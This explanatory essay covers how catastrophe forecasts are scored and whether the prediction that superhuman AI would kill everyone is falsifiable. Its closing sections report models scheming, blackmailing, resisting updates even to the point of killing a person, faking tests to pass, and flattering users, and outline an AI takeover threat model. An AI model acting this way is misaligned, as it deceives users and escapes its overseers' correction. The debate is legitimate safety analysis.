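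This is a good defence of a decision, but not of a forecaster who said 95 per cent when the evidence supported 5. The people who had to decide could have multiplied the probability by the harm themselves. Exaggeration takes that choice away from them and makes the next warning harder to believe. The evidence to look for is a record, made before the outcome, of the probability and consequences the forecaster had in mind. Tetlock adjusted his scores to allow for experts who overpredicted on purpose because they thought it the less harmful error, but Collins reports that none of the adjustments closed the gap between the dogmatic experts and the rest.

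The excuse also assumes that everyone knows which choice is safe. In 1976, one of the government's advisers had raised the possibility of making the vaccine and storing it until more cases appeared, which would have kept much of the protection and avoided most of the harm. Ehrlich's case is far worse, because he endorsed a proposal that rich countries stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, including India. But India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. If the governments that sent food had followed his advice, many people might have starved because of his forecast.

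### Do believers harden when a prophecy fails?

People often explain such excuses with a study of a flying saucer cult. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed extraterrestrials had told her that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that spacemen would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that when no spacemen came, Martin reported a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers. The psychologists concluded that people who have given up a lot for a belief, and who have other believers around them, may hold it more strongly after it fails and try to win converts. Festinger made this part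 of his theory of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's papers, including a recently unsealed archive box. He found that the group had been seeking converts for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had published letters about her messages in a magazine and announced a book of her teachings. According to the observers' own notes, Martin said before the predicted date that her job until the flood was to gather in recruits.

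The researchers had also interfered. Martin considered Riecken spiritually important and called him Brother Henry. When the spacemen failed to appear, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was losing his faith and begged for help. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge", so he couldn't let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin, who had been in despair, brightened up and wrote the message about the light. Kelly adds that Martin later recanted and that the group soon broke up.

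The notes on recruiting before the predicted flood are stronger evidence than the rest because they contradict the book directly, and Festinger's argument needed recruiting to increase sharply afterwards. The notes on Riecken show only that nobody can tell whether the believers would have given up without him. Laughead's speech is still a vivid example of what Festinger described, though he made it to a man who was begging him for reassurance. *When Prophecy Fails* was never the only evidence for cognitive dissonance, which psychologists have mostly studied in laboratories. Not everybody thinks Kelly's findings completely overturn the older view, according to The Debrief's article for general readers, *Alarm Bells Went Off*, quoted in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025).

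Studies of other groups mostly support Kelly's account of what happens after a prophecy fails. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s found no burst of recruiting when the apocalypse it predicted didn't happen. A Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions harmed their recruiting. Other scholars have concluded that many movements survive a failed prophecy, but Kelly replies that surviving groups are much easier to find and study than those that fell apart. He also says that two of the five groups one influential review cited as survivors, including Martin's, disintegrated immediately.

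So a failed forecast doesn't reliably make believers more fervent. Tetlock found only that experts change their minds too little, and that finding doesn't depend on the cult Festinger studied. Saying that a forecaster is only reducing his dissonance is also a poor reply to his excuse. Even if he is, the excuse may be true, and the bomb at Goldsboro may have been one switch away from exploding.

### The outcome and the reasoning

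If a fair die lands on six, someone who predicted that it wouldn't still reasoned well, and someone who predicted a six because he dreamed about it still reasoned badly. Judging a forecaster's reasoning means asking what she could have known at the time and whether it supported the probability she gave. A single outcome is relevant but seldom strong evidence about her reasoning, and knowing it tempts people to change their view of what she could have known.

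Snow's forecast does badly by this standard, and would have done badly even if the Goldsboro bomb had exploded. To be 95 per cent sure of an explosion within ten years, he needed a yearly chance of about 26 per cent, but by 1960 fifteen years had passed without one. There had been fewer weapons for most of that time, so the rate could have been rising, but he offered no estimate of it. Like Russell, he didn't justify the step from "sooner or later" to a date. This also affected his advice, which was that no sane man hesitates between a risk and a certainty. If the certainty was also only a risk, his audience had to compare the two. They might well have preferred a test ban anyway, but he hadn't given them the information they needed to decide.

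Ehrlich had less excuse, because harvests were already increasing when he wrote. An American aid official coined the phrase "green revolution" in March 1968 to describe them. Nobody could have been sure that the increases would continue, and Borlaug warned in 1970 that they had brought only temporary relief. But given the evidence available, a careful forecaster might have called mass famine a serious possibility and could not have called it inevitable.

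Successful forecasts deserve the same scrutiny as failed ones. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later calculated that Ehrlich would have won the metals bet in most of the ten-year periods since 1900. Simon may still have been right that people find substitutes for scarce materials, but his win is weaker evidence for this than his admirers suppose.

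## How can a forecast be scored if its outcome leaves no one to score it?

A reader who wants to compare many forecasters can't examine the reasoning behind every forecast, so it helps to give each one a mark. The best-known mark is the *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, the year of Russell's essay:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave rain an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

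The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best score she can expect by stating what she really believes. Suppose she believes the probability is q but reports p. The penalty she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, because her report doesn't appear in it. The term (p − q)² is zero when she reports q and positive otherwise, so exaggerating in either direction worsens her expected score.

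Some rules that look just as reasonable are improper. If the penalty were the distance between p and o rather than its square, a forecaster who believed there was a 30 per cent chance of rain would expect a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 30 per cent and 0.30 for forecasting zero.

### When only survivors keep score

Now let the event be human extinction by 2100. If it happens, nobody is left to impose the penalty (1 − p)². Anyone who keeps score lives in a future where the answer was "no", so the penalty is always p². The forecaster should expect a penalty of

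(1 − q)p²

which is lowest at p = 0 whatever she believes, unless she is certain of extinction. A forecaster who is 90 per cent sure that everyone will die and one who finds the idea absurd both do best by reporting zero.

Other scoring systems have the same fault. The public forecasting site GJ Open ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. If the crowd reports c, a forecaster who reports p has a margin of p² − c² on the extinction question, and zero is still her best report.

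Some betting sites cancel a question if everyone dies. For example, Manifold's question *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is about whether Yudkowsky will then admit that he was wrong, and it is void if every human dies within 24 months of the automation. This rule makes sense for a question about what survivors will do, and it works like the called-off bet on world government. But if a site cancels a question about extinction itself whenever the answer is "yes", it scores forecasts only when the answer is "no".

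A forecaster may report honestly anyway, out of conscience or professional pride. But her readers have to trust that she has, and a colleague who gives the catastrophe a probability of zero will get a better score if anyone survives to score them.

### Asking about something else

The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters about disasters that most people would survive, or about developments that should come before the disaster. People can then impose both penalties. But even a forecast of a disaster with many survivors can be hard to score.

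The British astronomer Martin Rees wagered on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event, within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, with $400 going to charity. Covid-19 then killed well over a million people. The wording excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on whether the virus had spread from an animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

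When the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin. The two men nevertheless agreed to wait, as they explain in their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both, reports that they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. This rule came from a question that a user called Tamay and some co-authors had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. The question resolved as "no", so Pinker won.

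Shortly before the deadline, Pinker told Ridley that he expected to win but put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. These beliefs were consistent because the bet depended on what health agencies would say, and most had said nothing. In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) admitted that neither man had foreseen such an ambiguous chain of events and agreed that winning did not settle the scientific question. That question is still open, though 23 of the 27 original members of a World Health Organization advisory group write in Nature's *COVID’s origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal source.

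Rees and Pinker's bet specified a number and a date but no judge, no standard of proof and no rule for what to do if nobody could determine who had won. They could have avoided this problem by betting on a million deaths from any new disease. Rees would have won that bet easily, but we would have learned almost nothing from it about the dangers of biotechnology.

A more recent bet has much tighter terms. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an August 2026 bet on whether US output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent. Growth counts only from the previous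 peak, so an ordinary recovery from a slump can't win the bet.

This bet will test a belief about how fast AI could change the economy. Its result will be only indirect evidence about catastrophe, since AI could produce enormous growth without killing anyone, or kill everyone before growth became unusual.

### Conditional questions

Forecasters can connect questions that survivors can answer to the one they can't by dividing the route to extinction into steps. Let *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, be an AI system that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do. One route is then

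P(extinction by this route) = P(AGI) × P(loss of control | AGI) × P(extinction | loss of control)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 50, 20 and 10 per cent gives 1 per cent. A fuller tree would have several routes and a branch for routes nobody has described.

If humanity survives, people can score the forecasts about AGI and, if AGI arrives, the forecasts about loss of control. A forecaster who was badly wrong about either should revise her overall probability. But nobody can properly score the last step, and two people who agree about everything else may still differ on it by a factor of a hundred.

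Conditional forecasts also don't always show what causes what, as with the treaty that was only a sign of a calm world. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, point out that a forecaster who is sure masks save lives may still predict more Covid deaths if the government requires them, because governments are more likely to require them when the epidemic is bad. They therefore ask what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged.

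Researchers also use conditional questions to find out where people disagree. METR (2025), which measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight experts in AI forecasting and ten *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The respondents predicted what would follow if various hypothetical advances in AI took place. Their answers can reveal disagreements but don't show who is right.

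In a separate study, the Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. They looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their estimates. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

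Suppose a worried forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and would raise it to 25 per cent if AI caused a serious accident by 2030 or lower it to 15 per cent if it didn't. A sceptic would go from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent after an accident and hardly move without one. The gap between them would shrink from about 20 percentage points to about 15 if there were no accident, but grow to more than 24 if there were one, even though both forecasters would have become more worried.

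### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal scoring* is meant for questions nobody will be able to settle. Organisers choose forecasters with good records and split them into two separate teams. They pay each forecaster according to how close she comes to the *other* team's median. She can't see that team's answers, but if she expects its members to be careful and honest, her best guess at their answer is her own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls this a *Schelling point*, an answer people can converge on without communicating.

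People can also converge on a bad answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They can say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, they all win and none of them gains by changing. Karger and colleagues solve this by supposing that Anna always works hard and that the others know it. To match her, Bob and Charlie have to work hard too, provided that everyone who works hard can expect to reach the same number.

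Karger and colleagues list four ways the method can fail:

- A forecaster who thinks the other team is too optimistic gains by imitating its optimism.
- One who has found an obscure piece of evidence gains by ignoring it if the other team probably hasn't seen it.
- Teams may be lazy.
- Friends on opposite teams may collude.

Large teams are less likely to miss obscure evidence. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a relevant article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent. The remedy for optimism is to recruit people whose records show no bias. But those records come from questions whose answers became known, so they can't rule out a bias about extinction.

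In an experiment in June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked online volunteers to forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They analysed the answers of 1,284 people in three groups. In one group, $100 prizes went to the five people closest to the truth. In another, they went to the five closest to a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the winners were picked by lot. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average, so more negative is better:

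| Prizes for | Median error |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the truth | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Nothing (winners drawn by lot) | −0.34 |

Rewarding agreement with the panel worked practically as well as rewarding accuracy. On a second measure, which also used people's high and low estimates, it did slightly worse, at −0.51 against −0.61. (That measure is not a proper scoring rule, since it favours people who give the same number for their high, middle and low estimates.)

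The experiment doesn't quite test the method that organisers would use for extinction. Participants tried to match superforecasters who were competing to be right about things that happened three weeks later. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) observes that this was closer to *proper proxy scoring*, which uses a good estimate of the outcome in place of the outcome itself, than to true reciprocal scoring. It adds that nobody yet knows how well the method works outside this setup. On a question about extinction, each team would be trying only to match the other. If both teams had the same bias, larger prizes for agreement would not expose it.

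Karger and colleagues also asked two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change the number of American deaths from Covid. The resulting ranking was plausible, but nobody can count the deaths under a policy the government never adopted. The exercise therefore showed that reciprocal scoring is practical but did not show that it is accurate.

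### Bets paid in advance

A pessimist who bets on the end of the world can't collect if he wins, so the economist Bryan Caplan has the optimist pay first. Caplan (2017) published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Caplan wins the bet if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if somebody in control of an AI ends the world on purpose, because the bet is about AI that nobody controls. If either man dies, his heirs take over the bet. Because the bet covers only one cause, Caplan would also win if a plague killed everyone in 2029, but nobody could collect the money. He would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

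If Yudkowsky values a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar now, the bet is worth taking only if he thinks the chance of the world ending by then is above 50 per cent. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage also goes unpaid if the world ends. At 2 per cent a year above inflation, a loan of $100 would grow to about $129 over the 13 years. A pessimist who can borrow at that rate should use the bank instead, however likely he thinks the end is, because he would owe $129 rather than $200 if the world survived and nothing if it didn't. Caplan called it primarily a bet on interest rates, because he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky by earning 5.5 per cent a year above inflation.

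The comparison isn't exact, because a bank wants monthly payments and Caplan will wait until 2030. Still, the bet is poor evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. He said in the comments that it did not necessarily reflect a strong view of his own. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan had won all of his, so he was trying to use Caplan's winning streak to benefit humanity.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second taker, Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. Because the term is less than four years, he is paying at least 19 per cent a year above inflation, so he must be much more worried than someone who took a cheap loan, or willing to pay for the publicity. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger prepaid bet, apparently with the same man, about survival to the end of 2027.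 Its author guessed that the yearly risk of extinction was about one in ten million. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90 per cent chance of bringing doom.

Larger sums make these bets better evidence, but they also give the optimist more reason to worry about repayment. The more sincerely a pessimist expects the end, the less reason he has to save money for afterwards. For this reason, one commenter in 2017 thought Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor depended partly on his views about AI.

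Caplan adds that people who really believed in doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. That would make sense for someone nearly certain of dying soon. But someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of the world ending by 2030 also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance she will have to repay the debt, so not borrowing doesn't show that she is insincere.

### The tournament of 2022

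The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on particular dangers made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions whose outcomes wouldn't be known in time.

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Participants exchanged arguments for four months, with rewards for being persuasive, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially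 changed the other's views.

That is a problem for reciprocal scoring, which works best when effort leads everyone to the same answer. Here two capable groups worked hard, and their forecasts still differed by a factor of eight. A forecaster rewarded for predicting the other team's answer would have to guess which kind of people were on that team.

If humanity survives to 2100, that will do little to settle whether the superforecasters or the experts were right. Survival is 99.6 per cent likely on the superforecasters' estimate and 97 per cent likely on the experts', a likelihood ratio of about 1.03. Finding out sooner or more clearly who was right requires looking at the other questions they answered.

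By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all short-range ones. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but neither beat the simple rules of predicting no change or assuming that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

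This overall tie concealed large differences on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
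| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. These results aren't independent, because a single wrong belief about how fast AI was improving could produce all four errors. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

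The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts had also expected faster change than the superforecasters in AI, where their error was smaller.

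The Institute also checked whether participants with better short-run accuracy gave different estimates of the various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### Updating on events

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey held between 20 April and 11 May. Since the previous summer, 264 experts and superforecasters had twice rated how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The question differed from those in the tournament, so we can't compare the results directly, but nine months of news seem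 to have narrowed the disagreement more than four months of argument did.

One question was partly answered before the survey closed. The panel had to predict the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

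The panel's forecasts for AGI are much harder to score. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *If* they do, the median expert gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it an even chance by 2047. An expert who holds both median views therefore gives AGI only a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

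A panel provides the judge that Rees and Pinker lacked, but it needs a clear standard, and the report defines AGI in two ways. The main text requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead requires it to beat the best human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The panellists must also be alive to vote. If AGI killed everyone first, the question would never resolve as "yes", so even on a question about AGI, scoring can penalise the forecasters who fear it most.

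Questions about a panel's future opinion are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report after critics found that it had confused forecasts of what panellists would say with forecasts of what would happen. Someone who expects 30 per cent of a panel to call progress "rapid" may be sure that the majority will call it slow, so her answer does not mean that she gives rapid progress a 30 per cent chance.

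### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

Records of long-range forecasts are rare, because someone has to collect the forecasts and then wait for the outcomes. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published an analysis of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasts covered slow-moving matters, such as which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

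So expertise can still help after 25 years, at least on some subjects. But the specialists could study how countries had acquired nuclear weapons before, and there are no earlier cases of human extinction to study.

A forecaster's good short-range record is a reason to trust her on the steps of an argument that resemble the questions she got right. The superforecasters' errors about AI are a reason to doubt their forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but those errors can explain only part of the disagreement about extinction. Suppose a superforecaster reached her 0.38 per cent by giving AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 and extinction a 0.95 per cent chance if it does. If she became certain that AGI would arrive by then, her estimate would rise to 0.95 per cent, still less than a third of the experts' 3 per cent. The result of a mathematics competition can't settle the rest of the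 difference, which comes from what she thinks would happen after AGI.

Forecasting tournaments can be worth running even if they never answer the long-range question. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that better forecasts would save a massive number of lives in expectation even if they improved only for the next one to five years. That is plausible for pandemics, where a few months' warning can matter greatly, but this short-range benefit is no reason to treat long-range estimates of 0.38 or 3 per cent as measurements.

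### A checklist, applied to Russell

A catastrophe forecast that other people can judge needs five things:

1. A deadline.
2. Outcomes that a stranger could recognise, a named judge, and a rule for cases where the facts stay unclear.
3. A probability for each outcome.
4. A catch-all with its own probability. One of the Institute's surveys offered three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and no way to answer "none of these".
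5. Intermediate predictions that should come out differently if the forecaster's reasoning is wrong. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, has enough of them for people to grade it before its story ends.

Russell gave a deadline and recognisable outcomes. He gave no probabilities or intermediate predictions, and he used an escape clause in place of a catch-all. His forecast could have looked like this, with invented probabilities:

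| On 31 December 2000 | How to tell | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans are alive | 10% |
| Barbarism | Some humans are alive, but fewer than a billion | 30% |
| World government | At least a billion are alive, and one authority commands all forces stronger than police | 30% |
| Anything else | At least a billion are alive, without such an authority | 30% |

The 30 per cent for "anything else" is about right if each of the five steps in Russell's argument had a 90 per cent chance of being right, and if there was still a 30 per cent chance of one of his three outcomes happening if the argument failed. He could have named the Royal Society as judge and told it to choose the closest entry if the evidence was unclear.

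Scorekeepers can't fairly mark the 10 per cent for extinction, but they can mark the rest by considering only futures with survivors. In those futures, each of the other three outcomes has a probability of one third. The Brier score adds up the squared errors, so if the outcome is "anything else", this forecast scores (1/3)² + (1/3)² + (2/3)², or 0.67. A forecaster with a closed list, who divided the survivors' futures equally between barbarism and world government, would score 0.5² + 0.5² + 1², or 1.5. One who gave 80 per cent to "anything else" and 10 per cent to each of the other two would score 0.06. This rule is proper for futures with survivors, because forecasters expect their best scores when they report what they believe about those futures. It also gives them no reason to lie about extinction, because that number doesn't affect their scores.

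Any evidence about the extinction figure has to come from the intermediate predictions. Russell could have given a 30 per cent chance that two nuclear powers would bomb each other's cities by the end of 1965, and a 25 per cent chance that a single authority would by then be inspecting weapons factories in both America and Russia. Neither happened, so he would have taken penalties of 0.09 and 0.06, while a rival who had said 5 per cent for each would have taken almost none. Two misses with such mild penalties would not have refuted him. But Russell turned 93 in 1965 and was still campaigning, so people could have asked him about the misses.

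## Is the forecast that superhuman AI would kill everyone falsifiable?

Strictly speaking, the forecast is falsifiable. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it in 2025 as a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If somebody builds superhuman AI and people are still alive long afterwards, the forecast is false. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, running that test would kill everyone, so their critics want to know whether any safer observation could count against the forecast.

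### What exactly is the forecast?

"It" is *artificial superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every kind of mental work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal that starts from the book's argument, gives this definition. Present chatbots don't count. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, Soares and Yudkowsky answer "No" and explain that they are worried about what AI companies will build next.

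*March to Stop Superintelligence*, a call on the book's website for a demonstration in Washington, gives a fuller version of the forecast. It predicts that everyone on Earth will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. Soares and Yudkowsky say they are not exaggerating.

Soares and Yudkowsky give no date. As far as they can tell, nothing in principle prevents a breakthrough tomorrow, but it could also be a decade or more away. They think it is much easier to predict that a technology will arrive than to predict when. That is reasonable, and the missing date matters less here than in Russell's 1961 book, because the forecast applies only once somebody builds a superintelligence. But these statements also set no limit on how long people could survive after that.

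If governments ban superhuman AI and nobody builds it, the forecast is never tested. It also doesn't apply if researchers first come to understand AI far better than they do now. And if people built such an AI and survived, a defender could say that it was not really superintelligent, or that its builders had used techniques unlike the current ones. To rule out these replies, Soares and Yudkowsky would have to name a judge, or list the abilities and training methods that count.

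### Which parts of the argument can people test?

For the purpose of testing, their argument has five steps:

1. AI companies don't write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers inside it, by a procedure called *gradient descent*, until its answers score well in training.
2. The result is a tangle of drives that produce good behaviour in typical conditions but differ from what the developers wanted.
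3. A much more capable AI has options that it never had in training, and the same drives then lead it to do something else.
4. A superintelligence can overpower humanity, and everyone dies as a side effect of whatever it is pursuing.
5. Developers can't learn from this mistake. Safety methods that they tested on weak systems must work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone.

The fifth step appeared before the book, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

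Nobody seriously disputes the first step. Researchers can test the second, and to some extent the third, on existing models by checking whether behaviour changes from one model to its more capable successors. The last two steps concern a system that doesn't exist yet.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published the best-known version of the complaint, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that November. They founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI systems, and they begin by saying that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. They therefore have a strong interest in the book being wrong. Yudkowsky isn't neutral either, since he has worked on the other side of the question since 2001.

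Their complaint is more careful than its title. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. But they think a credible theory should also make predictions about earlier systems, and they call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". When they looked for evidence in the chapter that explains why AI would have the wrong goals, they found an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company and its AI, Mink, but practically no experiments.

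Soares and Yudkowsky do offer evidence on their website, in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. They list six kinds of misbehaviour:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, blackmailed and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In an imaginary situation that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models were willing to kill a person rather than accept an update, or at least acted as if they were.
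- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks by faking tests.
- Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely *sycophantic*, or flattering, after an update.
- Several chatbots fed users' delusions, sometimes with fatal results.

They argue that a theory of "alien drives" predicts such cases, but the theory that AIs are easy to make nice does not.

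Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is human behavior. People blackmail, cheat and flatter each other, and Hitler was a real person. Barnett and colleagues also point out that most chatbots don't behave like this.

The list contains better evidence against the theory that AI is easy to make nice than for the theory that its drives are alien. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of blackmailing someone in a certain test if its drives are alien, the same chance if they are human-like but flawed, and a 5 per cent chance if developers can easily make it reliably nice. If it does blackmail someone, the likelihood ratio is 6 to 1 in favour of either of the first two theories over the third. The ratio between the first two is 1 to 1, so the result can't help decide between alien and human-like drives, which is the question Barnett and colleagues raise.

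Other cases are harder to describe as human. Soares and Yudkowsky mention conversations between chatbots that turn into strange gibberish, and a model that repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. S.K., who replied to the essay point by point on the forum LessWrong, adds the spiral-obsessed persona that GPT-4o developed and urged users to write about on Reddit. S.K. also points out that Grok was allegedly set off by an instruction merely not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that almost no ordinary person would respond to that by impersonating Hitler. So behaviour can look human and still have a very inhuman cause.

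Companies train AI models on an enormous amount of human writing, which is also a reason to expect the models to be fairly human-like. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, therefore doubts that their drives will be as alien as the book claims.

A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Barnett and colleagues thought the dispute about aliens was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Another participant answered that this may be a good argument, but it isn't the one in the book. Both are right. If the danger comes from any powerful agent whose goals differ from ours, evidence that models resemble people is much less reassuring. But a defender who switches to this argument should say so and stop citing bizarre behaviour as the main support for the forecast.

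### Did anyone predict these failures?

Barnett and colleagues also complain that Soares and Yudkowsky did not foresee today's language models or how easy it would be to make them act friendly, and that they later said their theory was compatible with both.

Some people credit Yudkowsky with predicting a different kind of failure, now called *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. A commenter in the essay's forum discussion pointed out that researchers knew about it before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a target but lost nothing for riding away from it, so it rode in circles around its starting point. In 2004, a Lego robot that earned rewards for staying on a track learned to drive up and down the same straight section.

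These cases show that the idea wasn't original, but a theory can gain support from a fact that somebody else noticed first. The support is limited because rival theories predict the same fact. Barnett and colleagues themselves name reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, so another example of it would hardly favour either side.

The analogy with evolution has a similar weakness. Soares and Yudkowsky compare training to natural selection, which gave humans drives that spread their genes until humans invented contraception. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like a person learning, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it too. A participant in the forum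 discussion replied that developers adjust all those connections using a scoring rule and an update procedure simple enough to fit easily into a genome. Access to every connection doesn't give developers fine control if they don't know what to change.

I don't expect either analogy to settle this. Researchers can test the second and third steps directly by training a model to hold a particular value and then checking whether it still acts on that value in situations unlike its training.

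### Does good behaviour count as evidence?

Millions of people use AI systems every day. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people "rarely, if ever" catch these systems plotting to kill everyone, which they think the theory would most naturally predict. (This was a claim about the models of 2025, and each new model can change it.)

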